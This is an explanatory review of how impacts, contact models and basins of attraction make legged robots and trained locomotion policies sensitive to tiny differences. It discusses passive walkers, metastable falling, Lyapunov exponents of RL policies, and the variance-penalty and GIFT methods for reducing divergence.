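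The order matters here because a push at one corner changes the velocity of the other. Exactly simultaneous landings are rare, but a walking robot usually has one foot on the ground when the other lands, and the impact travels through its body to the standing foot. Halm and Posa (2021) point out in *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact* that a single impact is then enough to make the result ambiguous.

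Most simulators choose one result by a rule of thumb. In *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts*, Halm and Posa (2019) instead compute a set of possible results. They start from Routh's 1891 method for a single contact. Routh's method builds up the impulse in small increments, applies friction according to the current direction of sliding, and stops when the contact point no longer moves into the surface. With several contacts, Halm and Posa let the impulses build up at any relative rates and collect all the final velocities. They prove that this process always ends, and they argue that the ambiguity reflects extreme sensitivity to the starting state, since a slight change in posture can change the order of the impacts.

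Their later paper applies the method to five simulated cases. In one, a two-legged walker takes a step with 156 degrees between its legs. Even a standard contact model, by Anitescu and Potra, allows the back foot to lift, slide or stay put from the same state. A more realistic five-link walking robot shows the same ambiguity. In another case, a disc drops onto two others to form a small tower. The standard model predicts only that the tower comes to rest, while the set also contains results in which it falls apart.

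These results are calculated, and Halm and Posa acknowledge that some may never occur. The set of results gives no probabilities and covers only impacts without rebound. It shows that the rigid-body model alone can't determine what happens.

A designer can sometimes avoid the problem. Seghete and Murphey (2014), in *A propagative model of simultaneous impact*, work out when elastic impacts have the same result in any order. They then adjust the shape and gait of a simulated robot with two legs and a tail until its simultaneous impacts have only one result. For perfectly inelastic impacts, they always get a unique result, but only because they assume that all the contacts stop at once, which Halm and Posa do not assume.

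### Steep slopes, true jumps and soft contact

At a graze, the velocity after contact depends steeply but continuously on the starting state, so a small enough deviation still has a small effect. At a true jump, two starts on opposite sides of a boundary lead to clearly different results, however close together they are. Examples are the block that may or may not break loose and the phone with perfectly rigid corners.

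If a pointed toe swings towards a stair at 1 m/s, it hits the vertical face at the full 1 m/s when it is slightly too low and misses when it is slightly higher. With a rounded toe, the impact speed changes continuously but still steeply with the toe's height. For a tip of radius 5 mm, a vertical overlap with the stair of 0.1 mm gives an impact speed of about 20 cm/s, and an overlap of 0.01 mm gives about 6 cm/s.

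Whether a graze looks continuous depends on which states one compares. In the shaken oscillator, the state at a fixed time after a graze varies continuously with the initial state. But *Chaotic, regular and unbounded behaviour in the elastic impact oscillator* studies the map from each impact to the next, which jumps at a graze because one run touches the stop gently while its neighbour misses it and has its next impact later.

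Near a graze, the Jacobian is very large but finite, so a run that often comes close to grazing tends to have a larger Lyapunov exponent. A true jump does not affect the exponent, because unless a run lies exactly on the boundary, a small enough deviation stays on the same side, where the Jacobian is ordinary. So a gait with a negative exponent can still end in a fall when a foot catches on a stair.

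Many simulators avoid jumps by making contact slightly soft. In Drake, for example, bodies may overlap a little, and the force pushing them apart increases with the depth and speed of the overlap. The right corner of the phone can then land while the left one is still slowing down, and the result lies between standing still and the full pivot. If a corner takes 0.1 milliseconds to stop at 2 m/s, these in-between results occur when the corners differ in height by up to roughly 0.2 mm. If it takes 10 milliseconds, the limit is roughly 2 cm. Softer contact makes the velocity after impact depend less steeply on the tilt, so a simulated robot may look less sensitive than a real one with hard feet.

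Outcomes still split when contact is softened. At some tilt, the phone turns just fast enough to balance on its corner. With slightly more speed it topples, and with slightly less it falls back. The state now changes continuously at every moment, but near this tilt the phone stays close to its balance point for a while before going one way or the other.

### Contact models and real impacts

Several groups have compared contact models with measurements. In *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (2017), Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues dropped a flat plastic object between two lubricated glass sheets, which kept it moving in a vertical plane. A robot held the object through the glass with magnets and released it with a random position and velocity, while cameras recorded it 250 times a second. Of 2,000 drops, 1,718 passed the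 quality checks.

Each of the six rigid contact models tested had an adjustable friction coefficient and coefficient of restitution. Even when both were chosen separately for every drop, the models could reproduce the measured impulse in only 35.5 to 45.8 per cent of drops, depending on the model. None could predict back-spin, in which the contact point reverses its sliding direction during the impact. The best overall friction coefficients were between 0.06 and 0.12, while a slow test on an inclined surface gave 0.3. The fitted coefficient evidently compensated for effects that the models leave out.

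Measurement noise explains some of the failures. When the contact point is directly below the centre of mass, a model can produce only a narrow band of impulses, and a slight measurement error puts the true impulse outside it. The rigid-contact assumption also contributes. In *Learning Data-Efficient Rigid-Body Contact Models*, Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017) trained statistical models that allow a twisting force at the contact, which a real contact patch can exert. After about 300 drops, these models predicted velocities better than any rigid point-contact model could, even one whose impulse was chosen afterwards to best fit the measured result.

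Soft-contact simulators did fairly well on a similar test, with some striking exceptions. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) tuned each simulator's stiffness, damping and friction to match 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table.

| Simulator | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 ± 8.2 | 16.5 ± 20.0 |
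| Bullet | 14.9 ± 8.9 | 16.5 ± 20.2 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 ± 10.8 | 21.7 ± 21.4 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. The rotation errors for Drake and Bullet vary widely because the simulated cube occasionally slid where the real one bounced, and settled on a different face. The average error of 16.5 degrees therefore combines many nearly correct tosses with a few that ended on the wrong face.

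Acosta and colleagues also compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Both simulators often closely reproduced the vertical motion of its pelvis during landing. But the comparison doesn't show whether the simulated robot would have stayed upright, because it covered only 50 milliseconds around the impact to limit the effect of other modelling errors.

These experiments measured how wrong a prediction is after contact. None of them measured how quickly nearly identical throws separate, so they aren't evidence of chaos. In a longer episode, the prediction error acts as a new deviation at every impact, which the loop may then enlarge or correct.

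### Contact that removes deviations

An impact without rebound can erase a deviation. If two balls fall onto a level floor from slightly different heights and don't bounce, their heights and vertical velocities are identical once both have landed. The Lyapunov exponent for those directions is minus infinity, because one impact multiplies the deviation by zero. The simplest walking models rely on a similar loss at every foot-strike.

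Friction determines which differences remain after an impact. Kong and colleagues consider a ball that lands on a slope without rebounding. If the slope is frictionless, differences in position and velocity perpendicular to the surface vanish, while differences along it are unchanged. If the ball sticks, all differences in velocity vanish, but the ball may stick in a different place. At a shallow angle, this can make a position error larger. For example, a ball that comes in at 10 degrees to the surface and is 1 mm too high lands 5.7 mm further along.

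Closing fingers can also remove position errors. Suppose two flat jaws, 10 cm apart, close at equal speed on a 4 cm box that can slide freely. Whichever jaw touches first pushes the box until the other touches too, so the box always ends up midway between them. This corrects initial offsets of up to 3 cm from the centre without a sensor, but it doesn't correct errors parallel to the jaw faces.

Compliant hands extend this to irregular objects. *Survey of Learning-based Approaches for Robotic In-Hand Manipulation* (2024) describes hands with springs in their joints and a single tendon along each finger. As the tendon tightens, the fingers adapt to the object's shape and can hold it firmly without touch sensors or a plan made in advance. But the springs and small manufacturing differences make such a hand hard to model precisely.

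Bhatt, Sieler and colleagues (2022), in *Surprisingly Robust In-Hand Manipulation*, tested how far this can go with a soft, air-driven hand that has silicone fingers. They wrote by hand a fixed sequence of 13 finger positions that rotates a cube by 90 degrees and then moves it back to where it started. The hand had no sensors, no model of the cube and no learned policy. The policy's slope in the loop's Jacobian is therefore zero, and any correction has to come from the physics. Observation errors can't change the actions, so the sequence has a perfect per-step certificate, but that certificate doesn't show whether the cube will fall.

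They tracked a 4.5 cm wooden cube through 33 successful runs from different starting positions. The starts covered 3.5 cm in one direction, 4.5 cm in the other and 23 degrees of rotation, yet the paths converged into a narrow band. The tracking shows how this happened:

- The little finger rises and pushes the cube sideways into place.
- The thumb and ring finger clamp it from opposite sides, which reduces the spread along the fingers.
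- A fast rotation follows, and the spread along the fingers increases again because only friction limits it.
- The thumb presses the cube against the curved ring finger, which aligns it and removes most of the rotation error.

The sequence includes a step that enlarges deviations, but the later contacts reduce them. When the hand repeated the sequence 15 times without a break, the cube stayed within the narrow band. In a separate demonstration, the hand rotated a Rubik's cube 140 times before an unexpected slip made the cube fall. The same commands worked on seven objects, including a cylinder, and at speeds that made the sequence last from 0.8 seconds to more than a minute. Bhatt and colleagues didn't measure a rate of convergence, but the repeated runs are good evidence that the cube's path is an attractor.

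The sequence fails with spheres and pyramids, and with cubes that start outside the tested range. If the cube lies too far towards the palm, for example, the thumb can't get behind it, so the clamping that would have centred it doesn't happen.

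## The boundary between walking and falling

The cubes that the soft hand failed to centre started outside the basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to a given long-run behaviour. Walking also has a basin, and a robot outside it falls. Within the basin, small deviations die out over the next few steps or stay within the bounds of the gait. Two postures may differ by too little for any sensor to detect and still lie on opposite sides of the basin's edge, so that the robot keeps walking from one and falls from the other.

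### The simplest walking model

The boundary between walking and falling is easiest to study in a machine without motors, sensors or a policy. A passive walker goes down a gentle slope, and gravity replaces the energy it loses at each foot-strike. *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still* (Coleman and Ruina, 1997) describes a physical two-legged walker that walks stably but topples from every standing position.

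Garcia and co-workers introduced the simplest mathematical version in 1998, and Obayashi, Aoi and colleagues (2016), in *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking*, use it to study the basin. Two stiff legs meet at a hinge. Nearly all the mass is at the hip, with a tiny mass at each foot. Let γ now be the angle of the slope, θ₁ the angle of the standing leg from the perpendicular to the slope, and θ₂ the angle between the legs. During a step,

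θ₁″ = sin(θ₁ − γ),

θ₂″ = (1 − cos θ₂) · θ₁″ + (θ₁′)² · sin θ₂ − sin(θ₂ − θ₁ + γ),

where a prime means a rate of change. The unit of time is about 0.32 seconds for legs one metre long. The first equation describes an upside-down pendulum, which accelerates away from the vertical. The feet weigh almost nothing, so the swinging leg doesn't affect it. The second describes the swinging leg as an ordinary pendulum hanging from a moving hip.

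The foot lands when θ₂ = 2θ₁ and the standing leg leans forward (θ₁ < 0). The model ignores the moment in mid-step when the swinging foot would scrape the slope. The landing foot neither slips nor rebounds, the other foot lifts at once, and the legs swap roles:

θ₁ becomes −θ₁,

θ₁′ becomes cos(2θ₁) · θ₁′,

θ₂ becomes −2θ₁,

θ₂′ becomes cos(2θ₁) · (1 − cos 2θ₁) · θ₁′.

The old θ₂′ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the walker's state after the strike does not depend on how fast the leg was swinging before it. Two numbers, θ₁ and θ₁′, are therefore enough to describe the walker at the start of a step. The step-to-step map, or Poincaré map, takes these two numbers through a swing and then a strike to their values at the start of the next step.

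On a slope of 0.011 radians (0.63 degrees), each step of the steady gait starts with θ₁ at about 0.214, or 12 degrees, and θ₁′ at −0.212. The standing leg slows to −0.062 as the hip passes over the foot, then tips forward and reaches −0.233 when the other foot lands at θ₁ = −0.214. The strike multiplies this rate by cos(0.428) ≈ 0.91, which gives −0.212 again, and the new standing leg starts at 0.214. Each step therefore starts in the same state as the one before, so the gait is a fixed point of the map.

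A small change in the leg's starting speed can make the walker fall. If the leg starts at the same angle but about 4 per cent more slowly, the hip never gets over the foot and the walker falls backwards. If the leg starts roughly 10 per cent faster, the walker tips forward before the other leg has swung far enough ahead to catch it.

### A thin basin with slits

Obayashi and colleagues first computed the set of starting states from which the walker completes at least one step, which is a long, thin strip. They then traced this strip backwards through the map. A state that leads into the strip gives at least two steps, a state that leads into the two-step set gives at least three, and so on, until the remaining set approximates the basin. The two-step set is a V inside the strip, and the three-step set has a slit in it. By eight steps, the set has become a pattern of stripes. A walker that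 starts in a slit falls, while walkers that start close by on either side keep walking.

They trace this shape to the upright posture, which is a saddle. Near it, deviations shrink in one combination of angle and speed and grow in another, in proportion to e^t. A step lasts about 3.9 time units, so the growth is roughly 50-fold. The foot can land properly from a fairly wide range of states at the end of a step, but because of this growth, the starting states that lead to them fill a strip about 50 times narrower. One edge of the strip runs very close to the starting states from which the leg would come to rest exactly upright.

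A timing mismatch causes the slits. A standing leg that barely clears the top moves slowly there, while the other leg swings at its usual pace. This mismatch bends the thin strip into a V when it is traced back, and tracing it back again repeats the distortion at a finer scale.

The gait can be stable despite the 50-fold growth within a step, partly because the foot lands when the angle between the legs is close to its turning point and hardly changing. A standing leg that tips slightly early or late therefore still ends the step in nearly the same posture.

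Obayashi and colleagues repeated the calculation on steeper slopes. At a slope of 0.011 every step is the same, at 0.016 the gait repeats every two steps, at 0.0178 it repeats every four, and at 0.019 it is chaotic. The shape of the basin hardly changes as the slope increases, but the attractor spreads out until, just above 0.019, it touches the edge of the basin and disappears. Beyond that slope, no starting state leads to lasting walking.

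Irregular steps and falling are separate events. On the 0.019 slope, no two steps are the same, but an undisturbed walker that starts inside the basin never falls. A small push can make the walker fall on the 0.011 slope, even though its gait there is perfectly regular and has a negative Lyapunov exponent. *Universal Dynamics of Damped-Driven Systems* (2022) describes the two as one progression, in which the steps become irregular and the robot falls. It also reports that the slope intervals between successive doublings follow the Feigenbaum constant, a ratio that many systems share as they become chaotic.

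### The share of starts with an uncertain outcome

Suppose the starting state is known to within ε. Its outcome is uncertain if the edge of the basin lies closer than ε. When the edge is a smooth curve, the share of uncertain starts is proportional to ε, so halving the error halves the share. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that systems with several attractors commonly need much greater accuracy than this. They defined an exponent α, now called the uncertainty exponent, by

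uncertain share ∝ ε^α.

A smooth edge has α = 1. For a fractal edge, α lies between 0 and 1 and equals the number of dimensions of the state space minus the fractal dimension of the edge. (The α in the bound on the discounted return was a different quantity.)

If α were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, halving the uncertain share would require an error 2^(1/0.2) = 2⁵ = 32 times smaller. A sensor ten times as accurate would reduce the share by only 37 per cent. In the two-number space of the simplest walker, the edge would have dimension 1.8, close to the dimension of a filled area, which is 2. To measure α for a particular walker, one picks many starts at random, shifts each by ±ε, and counts how often the outcome changes. The slope of the count against ε on logarithmic axes is α.

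McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) argue that fractal edges should be common in typical dynamical systems. Where the edge is fractal, the outcome margin can be tiny even deep inside what looks like the basin, because the nearest part of the edge may belong to a slit. Fractal edges also often contain chaotic motion, so runs that start near one wander irregularly before they settle into walking or falling, even if the gait itself is regular.

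### Walkers that fall eventually

Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, replace the even slope with one whose angle changes randomly at each step, drawn from a nearly Gaussian distribution. Each change knocks the walker off its steady gait, and the walker then moves back toward it. Eventually an unlucky change, or a run of them, carries the walker out of the basin. Byl and Tedrake call such walking metastable because it can last a very long time but is certain to end.

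Whether a walker is certain to fall eventually depends on the kind of disturbance. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) states that a passive walker on Gaussian slopes eventually falls, however small the variation, and a Gaussian distribution does allow a slope of any steepness. Disturbances with a strict upper limit may never make the walker fall. The same paper compares a walker with a stabilised head and one without. Both have stable gaits on even ground, but this can't show which is better on rough ground, so the paper uses the average number of steps before a fall.

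To compute this average, called the mean first-passage time, Byl and Tedrake divide the state space into small cells. They simulate one step from each cell for many possible slopes, which gives the probability p(i, j) of moving from cell i to cell j. If m(i) is the expected number of steps from cell i, then

m(i) = 1 + Σ p(i, j) · m(j),

where the sum runs over all cells except the fallen state. This is a set of linear equations that a computer can solve directly. When the walker forgets its starting state long before it falls, m is nearly the same throughout most of the basin. If q is the probability of surviving one more step, that common value is M = 1/(1 − q).

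Their first example is a rimless wheel, a hub with eight spokes that rolls downhill from one spoke to the next. On a slope with a mean of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, q is about 0.9999984, so the wheel takes roughly 640,000 steps before it stops. Each step removes about half of the remaining influence of its starting speed. Most failures begin at an ordinary speed and happen suddenly, so a monitor that waits for the wheel to slow down gradually would miss most of them.

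How long a two-legged walker goes before falling depends heavily on the shape of its basin. Byl and Tedrake's main example has a mass on each leg and a mass at the hip, and walks down a slope that averages 4 degrees. When the slope varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the walker takes about 180,000 steps before it falls. A second walker with differently distributed mass also has a stable gait on an even slope, but its basin is narrower, and it lasts about 20 steps on the varying slope. The first walker has about a 0.6 per cent chance of falling within 1,000 steps, and the second has about a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving 100.

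More variation shortens the walk drastically. At a standard deviation of 1 degree, the first walker lasts at most a few hundred steps. (Byl and Tedrake give 390 in one place and about 20 in another.)

Running without feedback is similarly fragile in simulation. In *How to run on rough terrains* (2018), a model runner with human-like proportions lasts 9.6 steps on average. Most runs end because the body rotates too far.

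### Repeated trials with real robots

Real walkers never repeat a step exactly, even in a laboratory. For *Design and Experimental Analysis of Legged Locomotive Robots* (2009), Villabona built an aluminium rimless wheel with eight spokes and rolled it down a 3.5-metre wooden ramp 99 times, always starting on the same leg. In 48 runs the wheel started on the ramp itself, which sloped at 10 degrees, and in the other 51 it first rolled down a much steeper section. Cameras recorded its motion 120 times a second.

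The wheel's speed settled after about two impacts in the first set of runs and about ten in the second. After that, the speed at impact still varied considerably, and two consecutive runs showed no common pattern from step to step. Villabona attributes this variation to details of the contact, such as the grain of the wood and small differences between the legs. The quick settling supports that explanation, because the effect of any difference in the release should have faded by then. Part of the variation may come from the measurement, since the legs vibrated after each impact and the data needed heavy smoothing.

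The experiment therefore supports the assumption behind metastable walking, that new disturbances enter at every step. It doesn't test the predicted time to failure, because Villabona analysed speeds and did not count failures.

Other legged motions repeat well. Byl (2008), in *Metastable Legged-Robot Locomotion*, programmed LittleDog, a small four-legged robot, to narrow its stance, turn by 90 degrees, widen its stance, step sideways and lunge. The robot replayed the joint movements on a fixed schedule, without measuring its body's motion. In three trials, its roll and pitch followed nearly the same curves. Each phase on two feet lasted only about 0.3 seconds, and the phases on three or four feet between them removed small errors. The stiff joints also helped. In a simulation of the robot, commanding joint angles made the pitch less sensitive to the starting position than commanding forces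 at the feet did.

The same robot was much more sensitive to small differences when it walked on diagonal pairs of feet. Its body then stayed close to a balance point, and they determined whether it tipped towards the front or the back foot. LittleDog could usually put that foot down, so tipping didn't have to end in a fall. Three trials are too few to estimate how often a robot falls, especially if it falls only once in thousands of steps.

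### What feedback changes

Most robots in use have motors and measure their own motion, so the numbers for passive walkers don't apply to them directly. Obayashi and colleagues argue that the upright saddle is common to all two-legged walking, and that their explanation should broadly apply to other walkers. The V and the slits depend on the details of the model, so another walker's basin may have a different shape.

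Feedback can widen the basin because it acts while a deviation is still growing. For a leg one metre long, a deviation from upright doubles in about 0.22 seconds, and a policy that acts every 8 milliseconds can choose about 27 actions in that time. A passive walker gets no correction until the next foot-strike. Because torque and foot placement are limited, some states still lead to a fall whatever action the policy chooses.

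Even a modest controller can keep a walker upright for far longer. Byl and Tedrake added a motor at the hip and a fixed push from the toe to a simulated walker, with a controller that chose the angle between the legs once per step. The unpowered version lasted about 9 steps on a 4-degree slope whose height varied by 0.5 centimetres per step. On ground that was equally uneven but level on average, the controlled version lasted on the order of 10,000 steps. When the controller also received the height of the next foothold, the walker lasted more than a billion steps. Byl and Tedrake optimised and tested the controllers on the same model, so a real robot would probably do worse.

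Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, apply the method to neural-network policies. Their simulated robot weighs 70 kilograms and has a torso, two thighs and two shins. A uniform grid over its 13-number state would be far too large, so they start from one state, simulate a set of pushes, and add a cell only when the robot reaches a state unlike any already stored. This works because the policies keep the robot within a small part of the state space.

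Talele and Byl trained one policy on flat ground without disturbances and another with random pushes. Without pushes, both walked without falling, but neither settled into a repeating gait. They call this motion chaotic based on plots of the states the robot visited, but do not report a Lyapunov exponent. They then calculated how long each policy would walk before falling if every two-step cycle had a 60 per cent chance of a 1,000-newton push lasting 8 milliseconds, enough to change the robot's speed by about 0.11 m/s. The policy trained without pushes lasted about 32 cycles on average, or 16 seconds, compared with about 10,467 cycles, or nearly an hour and a half, for the one trained with them.

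Apparent chaos in the gait is therefore a poor predictor of falls. The size of the gap is less certain, because Talele and Byl analysed only the highest-scoring policy from each kind of training, and the method treats similar states as identical.

Combinations of pushes can also be more dangerous than each push alone. For the second policy, Talele and Byl considered weaker pushes of 600 newtons in 40 per cent of cycles. The calculated time to a fall was infinite if the pushes were all forward or all backward. With both directions mixed at the same total rate, the robot fell after about 32,000 cycles on average, because some sequences took it to states that pushes in one direction never reached.

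## Divergence in trained locomotion policies, and attempts to reduce it

Talele and Byl called their simulated walkers chaotic because of the irregular pattern of states the robots visited, but they did not measure how fast runs that start close together separate. Young and Pugeault measured this for neural-network policies trained on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite.

### Exponents of trained policies

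The seven tasks were moving a point mass around a plane (the easiest), balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. For each task, Young and Pugeault trained three policies with each of SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, using different random seeds, and compared them with a baseline that takes no actions. The policies and the simulator were deterministic, and the compared runs started a known 0.0001 apart, so neither chance nor an unmeasured initial difference can explain the results.

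With SAC and TD3, λ was negative in the point-mass and cart tasks, so small deviations died out. In the walker and cheetah tasks, λ was positive for all three algorithms and the sum of the exponents was negative, which is the usual sign of chaos. Dreamer V3's average λ was 0.169 for standing, 0.161 for walking, 0.135 for running and 0.034 for the cheetah. When no actions were applied, λ was zero, so the divergence comes from the policies. Without motor commands, a walker presumably collapses and lies still, and a small difference in where it lies neither grows nor shrinks.

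In one demonstration, a SAC policy controlled the walker from starting states that differed only in torso angle, by 0.0005 degrees (about 0.000009 radians) in either direction. The runs separated clearly after about 50 steps. For a deviation of that size to reach 0.1 radians in 50 steps, it has to grow by about 20 per cent a step (λ ≈ 0.19), which is roughly in line with the values for Dreamer V3.

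Young and Pugeault originally described their work as the first use of the Lyapunov exponent on trained network policies, and later narrowed this claim to the full spectrum of exponents. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh and Ravindran, 2022) had already estimated the largest exponent for seven frictionless systems without contact. It was −0.16 for a cart with one pole, 0.32 with two poles and 0.81 with three. SAC still solved all seven tasks, so runs can diverge without contact and without the policy failing. These estimates cover only the time until the system reaches its goal, for example while the poles are swinging up, so they aren't evidence of lasting chaos. They are also rates in continuous time, which can't be compared directly with Young and Pugeault's rates per step.

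Divergence made the tasks harder to learn. Ramesh and Ravindran trained policies on trajectories that a neural network predicted 16 steps ahead. In a task with three poles on a cart, an ordinary network accumulated about 13 times as much error over those steps as a second network with the equations of mechanics built in. Only the policies trained with the second network succeeded at the task.

### Divergence without failure

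Walker Stand had the highest exponent of Dreamer V3's seven tasks (λ = 0.169), yet its policies earned an average of 973 out of 1,000 points. At that rate, a deviation of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 55 steps, so two runs that start almost identically are in quite different postures for most of the episode. Both still earn nearly full reward because the reward depends on keeping the torso high and upright, which the walker can do in many postures.

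Young and Pugeault also estimated an exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was negative in the point-mass and cart tasks, even for Dreamer V3, whose states diverged there, so the irregular motion evidently made little difference to the reward. In the walker and cheetah tasks the reward exponent was positive. The exponent is a rate of growth, so it doesn't show how large the differences in reward eventually become. On Walker Stand they can't have been large most of the time, or the average return would not have been 973.

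In other cases the return did collapse. Young and Pugeault took a SAC policy for Walker Walk and shifted the starting state in a fixed direction by various small amounts. The policy did well on average, but its return fell sharply for some shifts. They plotted the rewards of the three best and three worst runs, so the plot shows that such collapses occur but not how often.

As with the passive walkers, a positive exponent alone doesn't cause a fall. If the irregular motion stays far from the edge of the basin of attraction, every run keeps walking. If it sometimes comes close to the edge, some runs will fall, and a tiny difference at the start can determine which ones.

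The failure rate is therefore worth measuring separately from λ. Young and Pugeault argue that a chaotic policy is not a robust controller, because it behaves unpredictably in the long run even when its return is steady. That is a good reason to avoid chaos if, for example, a robot has to follow a particular path near people. For a robot that only has to remain standing, the number of falls matters more.

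### Penalising uncertain predictions

To reduce the divergence, Young and Pugeault changed how Dreamer V3 trains its policy. Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on imagined trajectories, each 15 steps long. The model is random, so repeated predictions from the same state give different futures. Young and Pugeault sample three of these futures and add a penalty to the policy's loss:

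penalty = Σ [Var(S(t)) + Var(H(t))],

where the sum runs over the imagined steps, S(t) is the set of predicted states at step t, and H(t) is the set of the model's internal memories at that step. The policy therefore has to weigh reward against the spread of its predicted futures. Young (2026), in *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos*, a doctoral thesis on this work, describes the penalty as a tuneable trade-off between performance and predictability.

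This variance is only a proxy for λ, because it includes randomness that the model and the policy add at every step as well as the growth of earlier differences. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty by moving to states that the model predicts well, even if deviations there grow just as fast. Young and Pugeault acknowledge that the method depends on an accurate estimate of the divergence and may work less well if the model does not capture the dynamics.

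| Task | λ before | λ after | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker Stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker Walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker Run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

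The exponent became negative only for the point mass. It fell by about 60 per cent for the standing walker and by less than 20 per cent for the walking and running robots, and it rose in Cartpole Swingup. In Walker Walk, a deviation of 0.0001 took 66 steps to reach size 1, up from 57, which is a small gain in predictability over an episode of 1,000 steps.

Young and Pugeault then added Gaussian noise to every observation in six of the tasks. The new policies clearly did better than ordinary Dreamer V3 in four and about as well in Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. The researchers attribute the improvement to greater stability, but the exponents don't fit this explanation well. The exponent fell by far the most in Walker Stand, where the new policy gained little, and the new policy did better in Cartpole Swingup even though its exponent had risen. The penalty may help in some other way, perhaps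 by keeping the policy in states where its model is accurate. With three seeds per task, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

### Rewards that leave part of the state free

In their later work, Young and Pugeault trace much of the chaos to the reward. The reward for Humanoid Walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso. Two policies that swing the arms differently can receive the same reward, so training doesn't push either one to correct a small deviation in an arm. A deviation that grows can spread through the rest of the body because the joints are connected. In the cart tasks, by contrast, a policy gets a high reward only by holding the whole system near one position, and SAC and TD3 learned to do that stably.

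Young and Pugeault go further and claim that stable behaviour emerges only when the reward constrains every dimension of the state. This is too strong, because a dimension can settle without help from the reward. An arm with enough friction in its joint stops swinging if the policy sends it no commands. Constraining the whole state doesn't guarantee stability either. In the simple tasks, Dreamer V3 had the same rewards as SAC and TD3, but its policies were chaotic. Its shorter training (one million steps instead of five million) may have contributed, as may its policy's memory, which carries information from one step to the next. A reward that leaves dimensions free permits chaos, but the algorithm and the physics also affect whether chaos develops.

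### Fine-tuning towards the best trajectory

GIFT, which Young and Pugeault published in April 2026, starts from a policy that has already learned the task and replaces the reward with one that covers everything the policy observes.

1. Run the policy for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starting states.
2. Keep the sequence of observations from the run with the highest return as the reference trajectory T.
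3. Continue training the policy with a reward for following T, and drop the original reward.

Suppose the robot's current observation o(t) is closest to step 412 of the reference. The target is then step 413. In general,

target τ = T[1 + l*], where l* is the step l that minimises ‖T[l] − o(t)‖,

reward = 1 / (1 + κ² · ‖o(t+1) − τ‖²).

With Young and Pugeault's choice of κ² = 17/3, the reward is 1 if the next observation matches the target exactly, about 0.95 at a distance of 0.1, 0.5 at 0.42 and 0.15 at 1. The target is always one step after the nearest point on the reference, so a policy that stays at one point on the reference does not get full reward unless the reference also stands still there.

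Young and Pugeault applied GIFT to SAC and PPO policies for the walker and a simulated humanoid, again with three seeds per combination. The exponents changed as follows.

| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker Walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
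| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

For SAC on Humanoid Walk, λ fell from 0.192 to 0.0034 after fine-tuning, while the average return rose from 920 to 940. Before fine-tuning, a deviation of 0.0001 would have grown to 1 in about 48 steps. At the new rate, it would take about 2,700 steps, which is much longer than the episode.

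The results are much weaker for PPO. The largest reduction in the exponent is a factor of 3.2, although Young and Pugeault write that GIFT lowers it by roughly an order of magnitude for both algorithms. On Walker Walk, the PPO exponent rose slightly, by less than the uncertainty of the estimates, and the average return fell from 961 to 904.

All twelve exponents are still positive after fine-tuning, but this doesn't prove that the motion is still chaotic. GIFT's target depends on the nearest point of the reference, not on the time, so a robot that follows the gait 20 steps late gets the same reward as one that is on time. The reward therefore doesn't correct the delay, and a delay that neither grows nor shrinks has an exponent of zero. Nine of the twelve values are below 0.007, which is roughly the error to expect after 1,000 steps, so they could come from either a regular gait or very weak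 chaos.

Comparisons with the earlier exponents are also unreliable. In 2024, Young and Pugeault simulated slightly perturbed copies of the robot from 20 starting states. For GIFT, they multiplied Jacobians along runs from 100 starting states, in a different version of the simulator. A perturbed copy may touch the floor at a step when the original doesn't, so the measured growth includes the effect of that contact. A Jacobian describes only infinitesimal deviations, for which the contacts stay the same. On Walker Walk, λ was 0.161 for Dreamer V3 in 2024 and 0.066 for SAC in 2026, but some of that gap may come from the difference in how λ was estimated.

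### Did stability improve the returns?

Young and Pugeault report that GIFT raised SAC's returns on the humanoid tasks by 9 per cent on average. Most of that increase comes from Humanoid Run, where the return rose from 282 to 346 with an uncertainty of about 94. The gains on standing and walking were between 2 and 3 per cent.

They attribute the gains to fewer falls, and show two runs from the same starting position in which the original SAC humanoid falls and the fine-tuned one stays upright. This is one of the few cases that connect a high exponent with an actual fall, but it doesn't establish the cause, because the two runs use different policies and the original one might fall from that position even if its exponent were low. A better test would make tiny changes to the original policy's starting state and count how often a fall turns into a successful walk.

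GIFT also trains the policy to imitate the best of 128 episodes, which could raise the return even if the rate of divergence, λ, stayed the same. Young and Pugeault do not compare the fine-tuned policy with one trained for the same extra time on the original reward, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than from GIFT's reward.

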